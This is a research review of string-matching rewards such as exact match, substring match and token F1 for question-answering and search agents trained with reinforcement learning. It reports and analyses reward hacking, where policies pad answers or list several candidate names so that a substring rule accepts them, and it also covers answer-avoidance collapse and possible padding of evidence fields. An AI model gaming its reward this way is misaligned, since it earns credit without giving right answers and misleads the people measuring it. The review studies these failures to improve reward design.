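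The rejection rate depends mainly on the questions. For every system, it is between 15% and 24% on Natural Questions and about 10% on TriviaQA. This may be because quiz questions usually ask for a name, while search queries also ask for dates, places and explanations, which can be worded in more ways. The rate of wrong answers accepted varies much more between systems. According to Wang, Cheng and colleagues, these errors usually come from responses that contain the reference but do not support it, for instance because they negate it or use it for another purpose. This is more likely to happen in a long response. Length does not fully explain the differences between systems, though, since ChatGPT-4 had a rate of only 1% on Natural Questions.

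GPT-3.5 in this study and InstructGPT in the study by Kamalloo and colleagues are the same model, OpenAI's text-davinci-003, so the two results allow a rough comparison of the rules. Without examples, the model scored 59 points below human judgement under exact match and 15 points below under substring match. Accepting the reference anywhere in the response seems to have closed about three-quarters of the gap. That fraction is uncertain because the studies used different question samples and judging standards.

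The effect on rankings is less clear because the paper prints two sets of human scores for Natural Questions. Substring match gives ChatGPT-4 61.8%, while the human score is 78.8% in one table and 80.3% in another. The precision and recall figures are consistent with 78.8%. Compared with the set containing that score, substring match swaps only two of the five systems, ranking DPR+FiD above ChatGPT-3.5 when people ranked it below. Compared with the other set, all five systems change places. On TriviaQA, substring match and people ranked the systems in the same order.

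### Answers that share no words

Risch, Möller and colleagues (2021), in *Semantic Answer Similarity for Evaluating Question Answering Models*, examined when the partial credit that F1 gives follows human judgement. They split pairs of answers to the same question into those that shared at least one word and those that shared none. Human judges labelled each pair as different, similar or the same in meaning. For each group, the researchers computed Pearson's correlation between F1 and the human labels. This correlation is 1 if the two rise together in a straight line and 0 if they have no linear relation.

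| Dataset | Pairs sharing no words | Correlation | Pairs sharing words | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 566 | 0 | 376 | 0.60 |
| GermanQuAD | 137 | 0 | 288 | 0.55 |
| NQ-open | 3,118 | 0 | 540 | 0.37 |

When the answers shared words, F1 did quite well on the first two datasets. The paper's human benchmark for the same pairs is 0.68 on SQuAD and 0.57 on GermanQuAD. When the answers shared no words, F1 was always 0, so if the reference was "40,000", it scored "tens of thousands" the same as a completely wrong answer. People still saw differences between such pairs. A neural network that Risch and colleagues trained or adapted to compare meanings reached correlations of 0.56, 0.49 and 0.31 on them.

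The SQuAD and GermanQuAD pairs also make F1 look somewhat better than it is, because both answers in each pair came from human annotators who had read the passage. NQ-open paired a reference with a system's prediction, as a training reward does, and the correlation was lowest there.

Ho, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale*, repeated the comparison with eight open models from 2023 and 2024, including Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2. The models answered questions about passages from four datasets, and the researchers judged 1,288 of the answers. The average correlation with the researchers' judgments was 0.22 for exact match and 0.40 for F1 when a score of at least 0.5 counted as right. The best judge model, Qwen 2.5 72B, reached 0.85. Lowering the F1 threshold to 0.3 raised F1's correlation to 0.45, and raising the threshold to 0.8 reduced it to 0.24. This suggests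 that F1's errors came mostly from scoring right answers too low.

These correlations may be too low, because the judged answers seem to include an unusually large share that fail exact match. None of the 161 judged answers from Llama 3.1 70B matched its reference exactly, although the same model's exact-match score was 61.0% on one of the four datasets and 34.2% on another. Ho and colleagues attribute the mismatches to details such as "93.5%" for "93.5", but a typical sample would still have contained dozens of exact matches.

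Their examples also show that which rule fails depends on the type of question. One question asks which profession two film-makers shared, and the reference is "actor". A model answered with a list of five professions that began with "actor". The human annotator rejected it, but Qwen accepted it, as would substring match. Its F1 would be only 0.22. Another question asks for a number of field goals, and the reference is "2". The answer "Two field goals between 25 and 40 yards were made" is right but has an F1 of 0. Substring match accepts it only because "25" contains a 2.

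### Measurements on newer models

For more recent models, agreement with human judges depends heavily on the form of the answer. *ListQA* (Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran, 2026) asked GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Qwen 3.5 for lists of facts, such as the awards a film had won. A program extracted the entries and paired each with the most similar entry in the reference list. Human graders then judged 3,313 entries. A word-overlap rule accepted an entry if its ROUGE-1 score, a measure similar to token F1, was at least 0.5. This rule agreed with the graders on 89.3% of the entries, and a judge model, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92.8%.

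Only about 28% of the entries were right, so a rule that rejected everything would have agreed with the graders about 72% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this kind of chance agreement:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here p<sub>o</sub> is the observed agreement, and p<sub>e</sub> is the agreement expected if the rule and the graders accepted entries at their actual rates but independently of each other. If both accept 28% of entries, p<sub>e</sub> is 0.28² + 0.72², or about 0.60. A p<sub>o</sub> of 0.893 then gives a kappa of about 0.735, the value in the paper. The judge model's kappa was 0.793. The same calculation gives a kappa of about 0.66 for the combined EVOUNA results on Natural Questions.

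Correcting for chance agreement can make a large difference. *Reliability without Validity* (2026), a study of judge models, found that raw agreement of 80% to 85% on one benchmark corresponded to a kappa of only about 0.48. But kappa can also be misleadingly low. *CLEV* (2025), another study of judge models, notes that this can happen despite high agreement when nearly all the answers belong to one class, as on TriviaQA. The two error rates avoid both problems, but ListQA does not report them for the overlap rule.

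Word overlap probably did well on ListQA because the entries were short. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran note that most were names, dates, numbers or titles, which people rarely paraphrase. The short marked answers in *Search-R1* are more like these entries than like the full responses in EVOUNA. A training run that asks for a brief answer between tags may therefore reject fewer right answers than the 2023 studies suggest.

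Rule-based verifiers for mathematical answers can recognise some equivalent expressions as well as identical strings. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) tested one on answers from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. On four datasets, the verifier accepted almost no wrong answers and rejected between 8% and 22% of the right ones. GPT-4o supplied the labels, so these figures measure agreement with another model, not people. In a smaller test with human labels, *Toward Automated Robustness Evaluation of Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compared a rule with a judge model on 400 answers from four open models. Such rules usually take the last number in the response as the answer. The rule had slightly higher precision than the judge model but missed more right answers.

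Outside mathematics, the same kind of verifier can fail much more often. *General-Reasoner* (2025) collected 50,000 answers to questions from many subjects, all of which Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash had accepted. A verifier based on the program Math-Verify accepted only 22.2% of them, and it did worst on lists and plain text. Gemini makes mistakes too, so some of the answers the verifier rejected may have been wrong. The sample also can't be used to measure how often the verifier accepts wrong answers, because it excluded answers that Gemini rejected.

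Replacing the rule with a language model does not remove the imbalance between the two errors. In *VerifyBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025), experts labelled 3,989 responses from the reasoning model QwQ-32B to university-level and competition questions in four sciences. xVerify-9B-C, a model trained to check answers, had the highest overall accuracy, at 91.0%, but in mathematics its accuracy was 83.0% and it accepted only 54.1% of the right answers. The general-purpose model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct accepted 92.0% of them, but its accuracy was lower, at 78.2%, so it must have accepted more wrong answers.

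### Why training changes the error rates

All these figures depend on which answers the rule was applied to. Ho and colleagues tested eight models on the same questions, and the correlation between F1 and human judgement ranged from 0.24 to 0.63 across the models. In EVOUNA, GPT-3.5 also judged the other systems' answers, and its agreement with people fell from 93.6% on DPR+FiD's short answers to 69.5% on Bing Chat's answers. Reinforcement learning also changes the answers, moving them toward whatever the rule accepts.

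For right answers, this can make the rule more reliable, because a policy that learns to write "1995" instead of a full sentence no longer loses the reward for its phrasing. The 64 examples had a similar effect on InstructGPT. They raised its exact-match score by 21 points, from 12.6% to 33.9%, but its score from human judges by only 4 points, so most of the apparent improvement came from wording. Someone who followed a training run by its exact-match reward could mistake a similar change of style for new knowledge.

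Training has the reverse effect on wrong answers, because it makes the ones that the rule accepts more common. Suppose a policy starts with error rates close to those in EVOUNA and trains on substring match. It learns the references' wording for the 72 questions in every 100 that it can answer. For the other 28, it learns to list several candidates, and half of the lists happen to include the reference. A person would reject these lists because they do not settle on an answer.

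| Out of 100 answers | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right and accepted | 57 | 72 |
| Right and rejected | 15 | 0 |
| Wrong and rejected | 27 | 14 |
| Wrong and accepted | 1 | 14 |
| Agreement with a person | 84% | 86% |

In this invented example, agreement rises slightly after training, although the rule now accepts half of the wrong answers instead of one in 28. The number of wrong answers among those rewarded rises from 1 of 58 to 14 of 86. A test on the original answers could not have predicted this increase, because the policy rarely gave such lists before training.

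Small human-labeled samples can also miss rare exploits. If one answer in a thousand exploits a loophole, a check of 300 answers has about a 74% chance of containing none. A training run of 5.3 million responses, like that of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, would produce about 5,300 of them even if training never made them more common. In the studies with human labels, people judged answers from finished systems, not from a policy partway through training on the rule. To measure how reliable a rule is as a reward, people would also have to judge answers sampled late in the run, especially those the rule accepted.

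## What do models learn when the answer need only contain the reference?

A few projects have trained models on substring rules and reported how their accuracy and answers changed. *R1-Searcher* has the most direct comparison, in which Song and colleagues trained one model with each of three answer rewards: exact match, substring match and token F1.

### Three rewards for one model

The model was Qwen-2.5-7B-Base, a seven-billion-parameter model from Alibaba without instruction training. It first practised on 350 questions, earning points for searching at least once and for using the required tags, whatever its answer. It then trained with an answer reward on 8,148 questions, with 16 rollouts for each. These came from HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA (2Wiki for short), two datasets whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles. Song and colleagues tested the results on both datasets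 and on Bamboogle, a set of 125 questions of the same kind that they had not used in training. These are the substring scores, in percent:

| Reward in training | HotpotQA | 2Wiki | Bamboogle | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 62.0 | 29.0 | 28.0 | 39.7 |
| Substring match | 65.0 | 59.2 | 54.4 | 59.5 |
| Token F1 | 65.4 | 63.6 | 52.8 | 60.6 |

The model trained on substring match scored almost 20 points higher on average than the one trained on exact match. Song and colleagues suggest that exact match may be too strict for open-ended questions. But the difference was only 3 points on HotpotQA, and nearly all of the remaining gain came from 2Wiki and Bamboogle. The answers in 2Wiki are mostly names, dates and yes or no, much like those in HotpotQA, so strictness alone should not affect the two so differently.

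The paper's other scores make strictness look even less likely as the main cause. If exact match had rejected many good answers during training, the model might have ended up with right answers in the wrong words, and those would still share words with the reference. Since an exact match always has an F1 of 1, the average F1 of the remaining answers follows from the two published scores:

$$\text{average } F_1 \text{ of the other answers}=\frac{F_1-\mathrm{EM}}{1-\mathrm{EM}}$$

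| Reward in training | HotpotQA | 2Wiki | Bamboogle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.32 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| Substring match | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| Token F1 | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.22 |

On 2Wiki, the exact-match model's wrong answers had almost no words in common with the references. Its score of 29.0% was also below the 34.8% that OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini achieved without search. The run seems to have broken down on these questions, perhaps because the model stopped searching properly. Its responses did become shorter than those in the other two runs. The strict reward could have contributed by making success rarer, but the paper reports no repeat runs, so this run may just have been unlucky.

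The rewards also differed in scale, since F1 ranged from 0 to 1 while exact match and substring match gave +1 or −1. This cannot explain the difference between exact match and substring match, but it complicates the comparison with F1. Scale would not have mattered under GRPO, but the main recipe used Reinforce++, which compares each rollout with the whole batch. The recipe also subtracted 2 points for a response in the wrong format. A right answer earned 2 points more than a wrong one with substring match, the same size as the format penalty, but at most 1 point more with F1, so format counted for twice as much relative to the answer under F1.

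F1 led substring match by 4.4 points on 2Wiki and 0.4 on HotpotQA, but trailed it by 1.6 points, or two questions, on Bamboogle. These differences are small and there is only one result per reward, so the two rewards look about equal.

### Reports of very long answers

While designing the format rules, Song and colleagues noticed that the model trained on substring match often wrote long responses containing the right answer and extraneous information. They give neither a count nor an average length, and their test results show little sign of the problem. Subtracting the exact-match score from the substring score gives the share of answers that contain the reference and add something to it. Averaged over the three datasets, this share was 9.0% after training on substring match, 7.6% after F1 and 3.4% after exact match. Most of the additions must also have been short, because very long answers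 have an F1 close to 0, and many of them would have pulled down the substring model's figures in the table above, which are as high as the F1 model's.

The format rules probably explain why. Song and colleagues gradually tightened them in response to problems like this one, and the final version allows only a short final answer between the answer tags. If the comparison of rewards used that version, padding could do little to raise the model's reward. The extraneous text may also have appeared mainly in the reasoning, where it would not affect these scores.

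Short hedges such as "James Madison or James Monroe" could still have passed. Song and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to judge the answers of their main model, which they trained on F1, but they report no such judgments for the model trained on substring match. That model's score of 59.5% may therefore include some answers that a person would reject.

Sun, Qiao and colleagues (2025) also report long answers in *ZEROSEARCH*, which trained models to search by having another language model act as the search engine. In preliminary experiments with a reward they call exact match, the policy tended to write excessively long answers to increase its chances of including the right one. They called this reward hacking and switched to F1, which penalizes every extra word.

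Strict equality could not have rewarded this behaviour, because every padded answer would have scored 0. Sun and colleagues define exact match as equality after normalisation, but they give that definition for their final tests, not for the preliminary reward. The early runs probably used a substring rule and called it exact match, a confusion of terms that also occurs in other papers. If so, their observation agrees with that of Song and colleagues. Sun and colleagues give no lengths or scores for those runs, however, so their observation is anecdotal.

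### Better results with a two-way rule

The best results for a substring rule come from *LoongRL*, where Wang and colleagues trained models to answer questions about long collections of documents. They started with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a version of the same seven-billion-parameter model that can already follow instructions. Most of the training questions came from HotpotQA, 2Wiki and MuSiQue, a third dataset of multi-step questions. The researchers added unrelated documents around the relevant passages until each input had about 16,000 tokens. They also hid some of the questions in the text, so the model had to follow a chain of random codes from one document to the next to find the question.

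They then trained the model with four different verifiers. One was DeepSeek-V3, a large language model that judged whether an answer agreed with the reference. The scores on five test sets, in percent, were:

| Verifier in training | HotpotQA | 2Wiki | MuSiQue | NarrativeQA | QASPER | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 69.5 | 50.5 | 34.0 | 44.5 | 46.0 | 48.9 |
| Two-way substring match | 83.1 | 91.1 | 65.6 | 58.4 | 63.6 | 72.4 |
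| Exact match | 82.7 | 91.3 | 66.3 | 51.0 | 54.9 | 69.2 |
| Judge model | 80.0 | 87.6 | 60.0 | 52.3 | 54.5 | 66.9 |
| Token F1 | 79.5 | 86.4 | 58.0 | 46.6 | 55.0 | 65.1 |

The paper prints an average of 65.2 for the judge model, but its five scores average 66.9. The correction does not change the order.

Training on two-way substring match beat training on exact match by about 3 points on average, and the whole lead came from NarrativeQA and QASPER. On the other three sets, the two models were within a point, and exact match was slightly ahead on two. NarrativeQA has questions about books and film scripts, which people answered in their own words. QASPER has questions about research papers, and its answers can be phrases or whole sentences. Neither dataset was in the training data. Training on exact match added 6.5 points over the untrained model on NarrativeQA and 8.9 on QASPER, while training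 on two-way substring match added 13.9 and 17.6.

This may be because exact match trained the model to copy the terse style of the training references, which worked poorly on the freer questions. The two-way rule accepted fuller and shorter versions of the same answer, so it constrained the model's wording less. That would also explain why the two rules did equally well on questions with short, fixed answers.

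How much of the lead reflects better answers depends on how the researchers scored the tests. Wang and colleagues report accuracy and follow the evaluation of an earlier project, QwenLong-L1, but they don't say how they decided whether an answer was right. They probably didn't average F1 scores, because the untrained model gave one answer per question and all its scores are whole or half percentages. Marking 200 answers in each set right or wrong would produce such round numbers, but averaging F1 scores rarely would. They probably didn't use exact match either, since few people would phrase an answer about a novel in the same words as the reference.

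That leaves some kind of substring rule or a judge model. If a judge scored the tests, the two-way rule probably did produce more right answers. If the researchers scored the tests with the same two-way rule used in training, part of the lead could come from answers adapted to the rule. NarrativeQA and QASPER would make such adaptation easier, because their longer references contain many fragments that the two-way rule accepts. The poor results of the model trained with a judge don't settle the matter, because something else about that run may have held it back. It did worse than the exact-match model on all three sets with short answers, where the choice of scoring rule should matter less.

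Exact match and F1 rank in the opposite order in *LoongRL* from *R1-Searcher*, partly because the exact-match run in *LoongRL* did not break down on 2Wiki, where it had the highest score of all.

### How a short answer field limits padding

Wang and colleagues report no padded answers, although their rule accepts any answer that contains the reference. Their prompt tells the model to keep its reasoning outside the final-answer box, so candidate answers mentioned in the reasoning get no reward.

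The box probably also makes lists less common at the start of training. Pretrained models have seen many boxed answers that are a single number or name, so they rarely box a list, and training then has few lists to reinforce. The paper's printed examples from trained models are as short as their questions allow. One is "the Sun", and another lists the five variable names the question asked for.

The choice of questions further reduces the benefit of a list, which earns more reward than a single answer only when the model is unsure. Suppose half the rollouts in a large group give one name and half give a list. If the single name is right 40% of the time and the list contains the reference 70% of the time, the lists have an average advantage of +0.30 and the single names −0.30. On an easy question, where the figures might be 95% and 97%, the average advantage is only +0.05 for the lists and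 −0.05 for the single names. Wang and colleagues removed every question that a larger model had failed in all eight attempts, which excluded many of the cases where a list would have had the greatest advantage. The answers to the remaining questions were also in the documents provided, so a careful reader could usually find them and had less need to guess.

An instruction to be brief may not keep answers short on harder questions, because it affects which answers the model tries at first but not the reward those answers receive. The prompt in *ZEROSEARCH* instructs the model to answer between tags "without detailed illustrations" and gives "Beijing" as an example. If Sun and colleagues also used this prompt in their preliminary runs, the policy learned to write long answers despite the instruction.

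A format penalty can stop padding from raising the reward. In *R1-Searcher*, a padded answer that contained the reference would earn +1 for the match and lose 2 for breaking the format, for a total of −1. A short wrong answer in the right format also earned −1, so padding had no advantage over a wrong answer whenever the program detected it.

A fixed word limit would be easier for a program to enforce. Under a six-word limit, a model could still list three two-word names. If it had ten equally likely candidates, that list would contain the right one 30% of the time, while an unlimited list always would. Listing three names would therefore still get a higher average reward than giving one, and the model could still answer "yes or no". The limit would also reject correct answers that need more than six words, as many in QASPER probably do.

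### Longer answers that are still right

A model's answers can also grow longer without becoming evasive. In *SanSi*, Gan, Lee and Kang (2026) trained a small language model, SmolLM2-1.7B, on 2Wiki questions with a reward that didn't use the reference answer. For each question, the model read five paragraphs and gave eight answers. The distinct answers became the options in a multiple-choice question for a second model, SanSi, which returned a probability for each option instead of writing text. Each answer's reward was the probability of its option.

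String comparison played only a minor part in this. Two answers counted as the same option if they were equal after normalisation or had a token F1 of at least 0.8. "President James Madison" scores exactly 0.80 against "James Madison", so the two would share an option and receive the same reward. "Not James Madison" also scores 0.80 against "James Madison" and would join them. "James Madison or James Monroe" scores 0.57 against "James Madison", so it would form a new option that SanSi could rate separately.

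SanSi runs its input through the same layers several times, and Gan and colleagues compared rewards taken after one, two, four and eight passes. More passes made its judgements more accurate. After training, the researchers had a large language model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, grade the answers to 3,000 test questions against the references. The grader accepted an answer with extra words if they only added detail. It put answers that named several candidates in a separate class, which did not count as correct.

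All the answers that matched a reference exactly passed the grader. Subtracting the exact-match score from the share graded correct therefore gives the share of answers that were right but worded differently from the reference. All figures are in percent:

| SanSi's passes | Graded correct | Exact match | Correct but worded differently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 37.0 | 32.5 | 4.5 |
| 1 | 37.5 | 9.6 | 27.9 |
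| 2 | 46.0 | 19.6 | 26.4 |
| 4 | 51.1 | 29.4 | 21.7 |
| 8 | 52.1 | 32.2 | 19.9 |

With eight passes, the share of correct answers rose by 15 points while exact match stayed almost the same. Gan and colleagues attribute the difference between the two measures to the form of the answers. Hedging by listing several candidate answers cannot explain the gain, because the grader did not count such lists as correct.

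Three runs with four passes show the effect of length more directly, since they used the same reward and differed only in their random seeds. In two of them, answers averaged 3.4 and 3.5 words, and F1 was about 48. In the third, answers averaged 4.7 words and F1 was about 7 points lower, at 41.0, but the grader accepted almost as many answers (50.5%, compared with 51.4% and 51.3%).

After one pass of training, the answers were twice as long as before. F1 fell from 39.5 to 29.1, but the share of correct answers hardly changed.

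The experiment shows that answers can grow longer even when the reward gives no credit for containing the reference. Because it did not use a substring reward, it does not measure how often substring training produces harmless detail and how often it produces hedges. A researcher who sees longer answers in a substring run would have to read some of them, or have a grader separate added detail from lists of candidates, before calling the change reward hacking.

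How much extra detail the grader accepts is also a choice. A program that passes the answer to a database may need the bare name, and exact match would then be the better measure.

### Partial credit for evidence

A substring rule can also reward a model for finding the answer when it fails to give it in its final response. In *SIGHT*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained search agents to write a short summary of the useful evidence after each search, inside dedicated tags. If the final answer has no words in common with the reference but the reference appears in these summaries, the rollout earns 0.2. Otherwise its reward is the token F1 of the final answer, plus 0.1 if the model searched and the F1 is above zero. A rollout that breaks the required format loses 0.5 or 1.

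*SIGHT* uses a reward meant to distinguish an agent that found the right passage and misread it from one that never found it. A program checks whether the reference appears in text that the model wrote, and the update trains the model on that text. *Beyond Outcome Reward* uses a similar reward in its first training stage, but its program checks the text that the search engine returned.

This means a model could pad the evidence field just as it could pad an answer field. The formula sets no limit on the summary's length and does not check whether the search results support it. A model could copy the results in full instead of summarising them, or add names from memory in case one of them is the reference. Zhong and colleagues report neither behaviour. Such padding would do the user less direct harm than padding in the final answer, because the user would still see a single answer.

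A small reward can still have a large influence. Suppose seven of eight rollouts earn 0 and one earns 0.2 for its evidence. Under GRPO, that rollout receives an advantage of +2.65, the same as a fully correct answer would have received in its place. If one of the other seven answers correctly after a search and earns 1.1, the correct rollout receives +2.60, the evidence rollout +0.10 and the remaining six −0.45 each. The partial credit therefore has its greatest effect on questions that no rollout answers correctly, where rewarding only final answers would give the model nothing to learn from. A padded summary would also be reinforced most strongly on those questions.

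The rule can also score an answer that shares no text with the reference slightly above one that shares a little. A rollout that searched and has some overlap earns its F1 plus 0.1, while one with no overlap but the right evidence earns 0.2. The second therefore scores higher when the first has an F1 below 0.1. For a two-word reference and one shared word, this happens only if the answer has more than 18 words, so it should be rare when answers are short.

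Zhong and colleagues tested the contribution of the evidence reward with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a three-billion-parameter model. They report exact match on three datasets that mostly need one fact per question and four that need several, together with the average number of searches:

| Version | One fact | Several facts | All | Searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 42.45 | 33.44 | 37.30 | 1.71 |
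| Summaries without the evidence reward | 40.75 | 33.23 | 36.45 | 1.50 |
| No summaries | 42.32 | 32.82 | 36.89 | 1.66 |

The evidence reward raised the overall score by 0.85 points, and the model searched slightly more often with it. Almost all of the gain was on questions that need one fact. This is surprising, because partial credit should help most on long searches, where an agent has more chances to find the right passage and then go wrong. Without the reward, the summaries slightly lowered the overall score compared with no summaries, so part of the gain from the reward only offset that loss. All these differences are small enough that repeating the training runs could change the ranking.

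## Does token overlap train better than exact match?

Experiments have given conflicting results on whether token F1 or exact match is the better reward. F1 did better in Song and colleagues' experiments but worse in *LoongRL*, and two 2026 comparisons of search agents also contradict each other. There are good arguments for both rewards, and the studies differ in many training details that could change the result.

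### The case for partial credit

GRPO learns nothing from a question when all its rollouts receive the same reward. *SCOPE-RL* (2026), a study of rewards for reasoning models, therefore measures the share of questions whose rewards vary within the group. Under exact match, this share depends on how often the model matches the reference. If each of G rollouts has an independent chance p of matching, the chance that the rewards vary is

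$$1-p^G-(1-p)^G$$

| Chance of an exact match | 4 rollouts | 8 rollouts | 128 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 8% | 72% |
| 5% | 19% | 34% | 99.9% |
| 40% | 84% | 98% | 100% |

These figures assume that all questions are equally hard. When difficulty varies around the same average, fewer groups have mixed rewards. Token F1 raises the share of groups with mixed rewards because it also scores wrong answers that contain a word from the reference above those that contain none.

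He, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *What Training Data Teaches RL Memory Agents*, trained a seven-billion-parameter model to answer questions about long conversations. Their single GPU had room for only four rollouts per question, and exact match gave them no learning signal. Training began to work when they switched to F1, but the gains were small. The best of their three training sets raised F1 by little more than 0.01 on either test, after runs of about 45 to 106 updates.

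The problem is sometimes less severe. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) describes a model that rewrites search queries. With an all-or-nothing reward and groups of eight outputs, every output scored zero in 18.34% of the groups.

F1 can also train the model toward a wrong answer. When every answer in a group is wrong, exact match scores them all zero and the question has no effect on training, but F1 may score one wrong answer higher than another and so reinforce it.

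### The case against it

Partial credit also rewards near misses and some lists of candidates, as the formulas showed, so a model can raise its F1 without giving more right answers. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book of lessons from reinforcement learning, describes a search agent whose F1 reward held at 0.50 while its exact-match accuracy fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. If both figures come from the same answers, the average F1 of the non-matching answers rose from 0.32 to 0.38.

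Those answers may have been near misses or right answers with extra words. After Gan and colleagues trained a model with their best reward, 17.5% of its answers contained the reference together with other words, such as "Dr. Socrates (1935)" for "Dr. Socrates", up from 2.0% before training. Their grader accepted 95.6% of these answers and classed only 1.2% as hedges. A fall in exact match therefore doesn't prove that a model has become less accurate.

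*What Broke & Why* recommends a graded reward in which every increase requires a more correct answer. Token F1 only partly meets this condition, since a wrong date or name can share words with the right one.

Whether F1 trains better than exact match should depend on how often the model already matches the reference. When matches are rare, F1 provides a training signal that exact match does not. But if matches are common enough that most groups already have mixed rewards, F1 mainly adds its own errors to those rewards.

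### A comparison that exact match won

Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?*, rebuilt *Search-R1* and changed one part at a time. They trained Qwen2.5 models with three and seven billion parameters on Natural Questions and HotpotQA for 600 steps, then tested them on seven datasets. To test different rewards, they used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). PPO sampled one response per question and compared its reward with the prediction of a second network, the critic, instead of with a group average as in GRPO.

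The third reward in their comparison, F1+, is token F1 with two penalties:

$$R_{F1+}=F_1-0.1\,[\text{no search}]-0.1\,[\text{no answer}]$$

Each bracket is 1 if the rollout omits that action and 0 otherwise. The average scores, in percent, were:

| Model | Reward | Exact match | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | F1 | 39.1 | 47.1 |
| 7B | Exact match | 42.2 | 49.6 |
| 7B | F1+ | 42.9 | 52.5 |
| 3B | F1 | 28.8 | 35.0 |
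| 3B | Exact match | 29.7 | 35.2 |
| 3B | F1+ | 32.1 | 40.0 |

Training the larger model on exact match worked better than training it on F1, even when the test measured F1, but the two rewards did almost the same with the smaller model. The larger model's results also varied by dataset. On 2Wiki, it gave more exact matches when trained on F1 (39.2%) than when trained on exact match (36.0%).

The F1 runs also produced slightly longer answers. During the first 250 steps, while training was still stable, answer length averaged 2.85 with F1 and 2.42 with exact match (the paper does not say whether it counts words or tokens). The formulas predict longer answers with F1, but a difference of 0.43 seems too small to explain the lower scores.

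The larger problem was that the F1 runs collapsed. The overall score dropped sharply and the share of questions answered also fell, but accuracy on the answered questions stayed fairly steady. Xu and colleagues call this answer avoidance, and the penalties stopped it in both models.

### Does a score of zero explain the missing answers?

Xu and colleagues attribute the collapse to the reward giving zero to both missing and wrong answers. They argue that the policy therefore drifts into giving no answer, which is the simpler behaviour.

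This cannot explain why F1 collapsed and exact match did not, because exact match also gives zero to both missing and wrong answers. F1 gives a stronger incentive to answer, since a wrong answer often shares a word with the reference. The published scores for the larger F1 model imply that its responses without an exact match still had an average F1 of 0.13, even counting any missing answers as zero. Exact match would have scored all of those responses zero. Neither reward penalized searching or writing, so skipping the answer did not avoid a penalty either.

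Their own exact-match runs failed in the same way under a different prompt. The comparison of rewards used a prompt that lets the model search and answer directly. With the original *Search-R1* prompt, which requires reasoning between tags before each action, the model trained on exact match eventually filled its responses with repeated reasoning tags. In one example, it looks up when the first Curious George book came out and writes "1941" repeatedly inside the tags, but never gives it as a final answer. That answer would have been wrong, since the reference was 1939.

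Other projects have trained on F1 without a collapse. Wan and colleagues gave a missing answer a reward of 0 and used GRPO with groups of eight. After 320 steps, their agent answered 61.4% of the test questions correctly, so it was still answering most of them.

F1 may still have contributed to the collapse in a way the explanation doesn't cover. Both F1 runs collapsed, while neither exact-match run with the same prompt did. But that is only four runs, and the paper reports no repeats with other random seeds.

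Penalizing missing answers could help regardless of what caused the problem, so the success of the penalties does not identify the cause. Xu and colleagues also did not train on exact match with the same penalties, so some or all of the improvement of F1 with penalties over exact match could come from the penalties alone.

The size of that improvement also changed with the algorithm. Xu and colleagues trained on both rewards with REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm that does without a critic. These are the exact-match scores, in percent:

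| Model | Algorithm | Exact-match reward | F1+ | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | PPO | 42.2 | 42.9 | 0.7 |
| 7B | REINFORCE | 42.5 | 44.2 | 1.7 |
| 3B | PPO | 29.7 | 32.1 | 2.4 |
| 3B | REINFORCE | 32.8 | 33.1 | 0.3 |

The paper reports 43.7 for the larger model trained with REINFORCE on exact match, but that is the average of two group averages. The average of the seven scores is 42.5, which can be compared with the other figures. The four gains range from 0.3 to 2.4 points, with no clear pattern.

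### A small model with three seeds

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026) got the opposite ranking with a much smaller model, Qwen3.5-0.8B. They trained it on MuSiQue using GRPO with five rollouts per question, and the reward was exact match, F1, or F1 with a floor. The floor gave 0.1 to a rollout in the right format whose answer shared no words with the reference. They trained each version with three random seeds and kept everything else the same.

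Their computing budget limited the three seeds to 180, 230 and 312 steps. They tested the model every ten steps on 51,713 questions from seven datasets and reported the best result from each run. The average exact-match scores, in percent, were:

| Steps included | Reward | Seed 42 | Seed 43 | Seed 44 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 180 | F1 with floor | 32.2 | 29.2 | 30.8 | 30.7 |
| Up to 180 | F1 | 31.3 | 28.3 | 31.8 | 30.5 |
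| Up to 180 | Exact match | 30.1 | 26.4 | 24.9 | 27.1 |
| Each seed's limit | F1 with floor | 32.2 | 31.3 | 30.9 | 31.5 |
| Each seed's limit | F1 | 31.3 | 29.1 | 35.2 | 31.8 |
| Each seed's limit | Exact match | 30.1 | 26.4 | 31.8 | 29.4 |

Every run improved greatly on the untrained model's 9.2%. Up to step 180, exact match came last with all three seeds. If the reward made no difference, the probability of this would be (1/3)³, or 3.7%, for a reward chosen in advance, and 11% for any one of the three. But with the seed that was trained longest, exact match later recovered from 24.9% to 31.8% and overtook F1 with a floor, so it may just learn more slowly. The order of the two F1 rewards also varied between seeds, so the study does not show whether the floor helps.

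The ranking up to step 180 did not depend on the choice of metric. The exact-match runs also had the lowest token F1 and the lowest score on substring match, which no run trained on (30.0%, compared with 37.0% for the F1 runs and 35.3% for the runs using F1 with a floor).

But the test questions were also used to pick the best checkpoint from each run, which raises all the scores somewhat, perhaps by different amounts. Jayadas and colleagues consider only the 6.9-point gap between F1 and exact match at seed 44 clearly larger than this effect.

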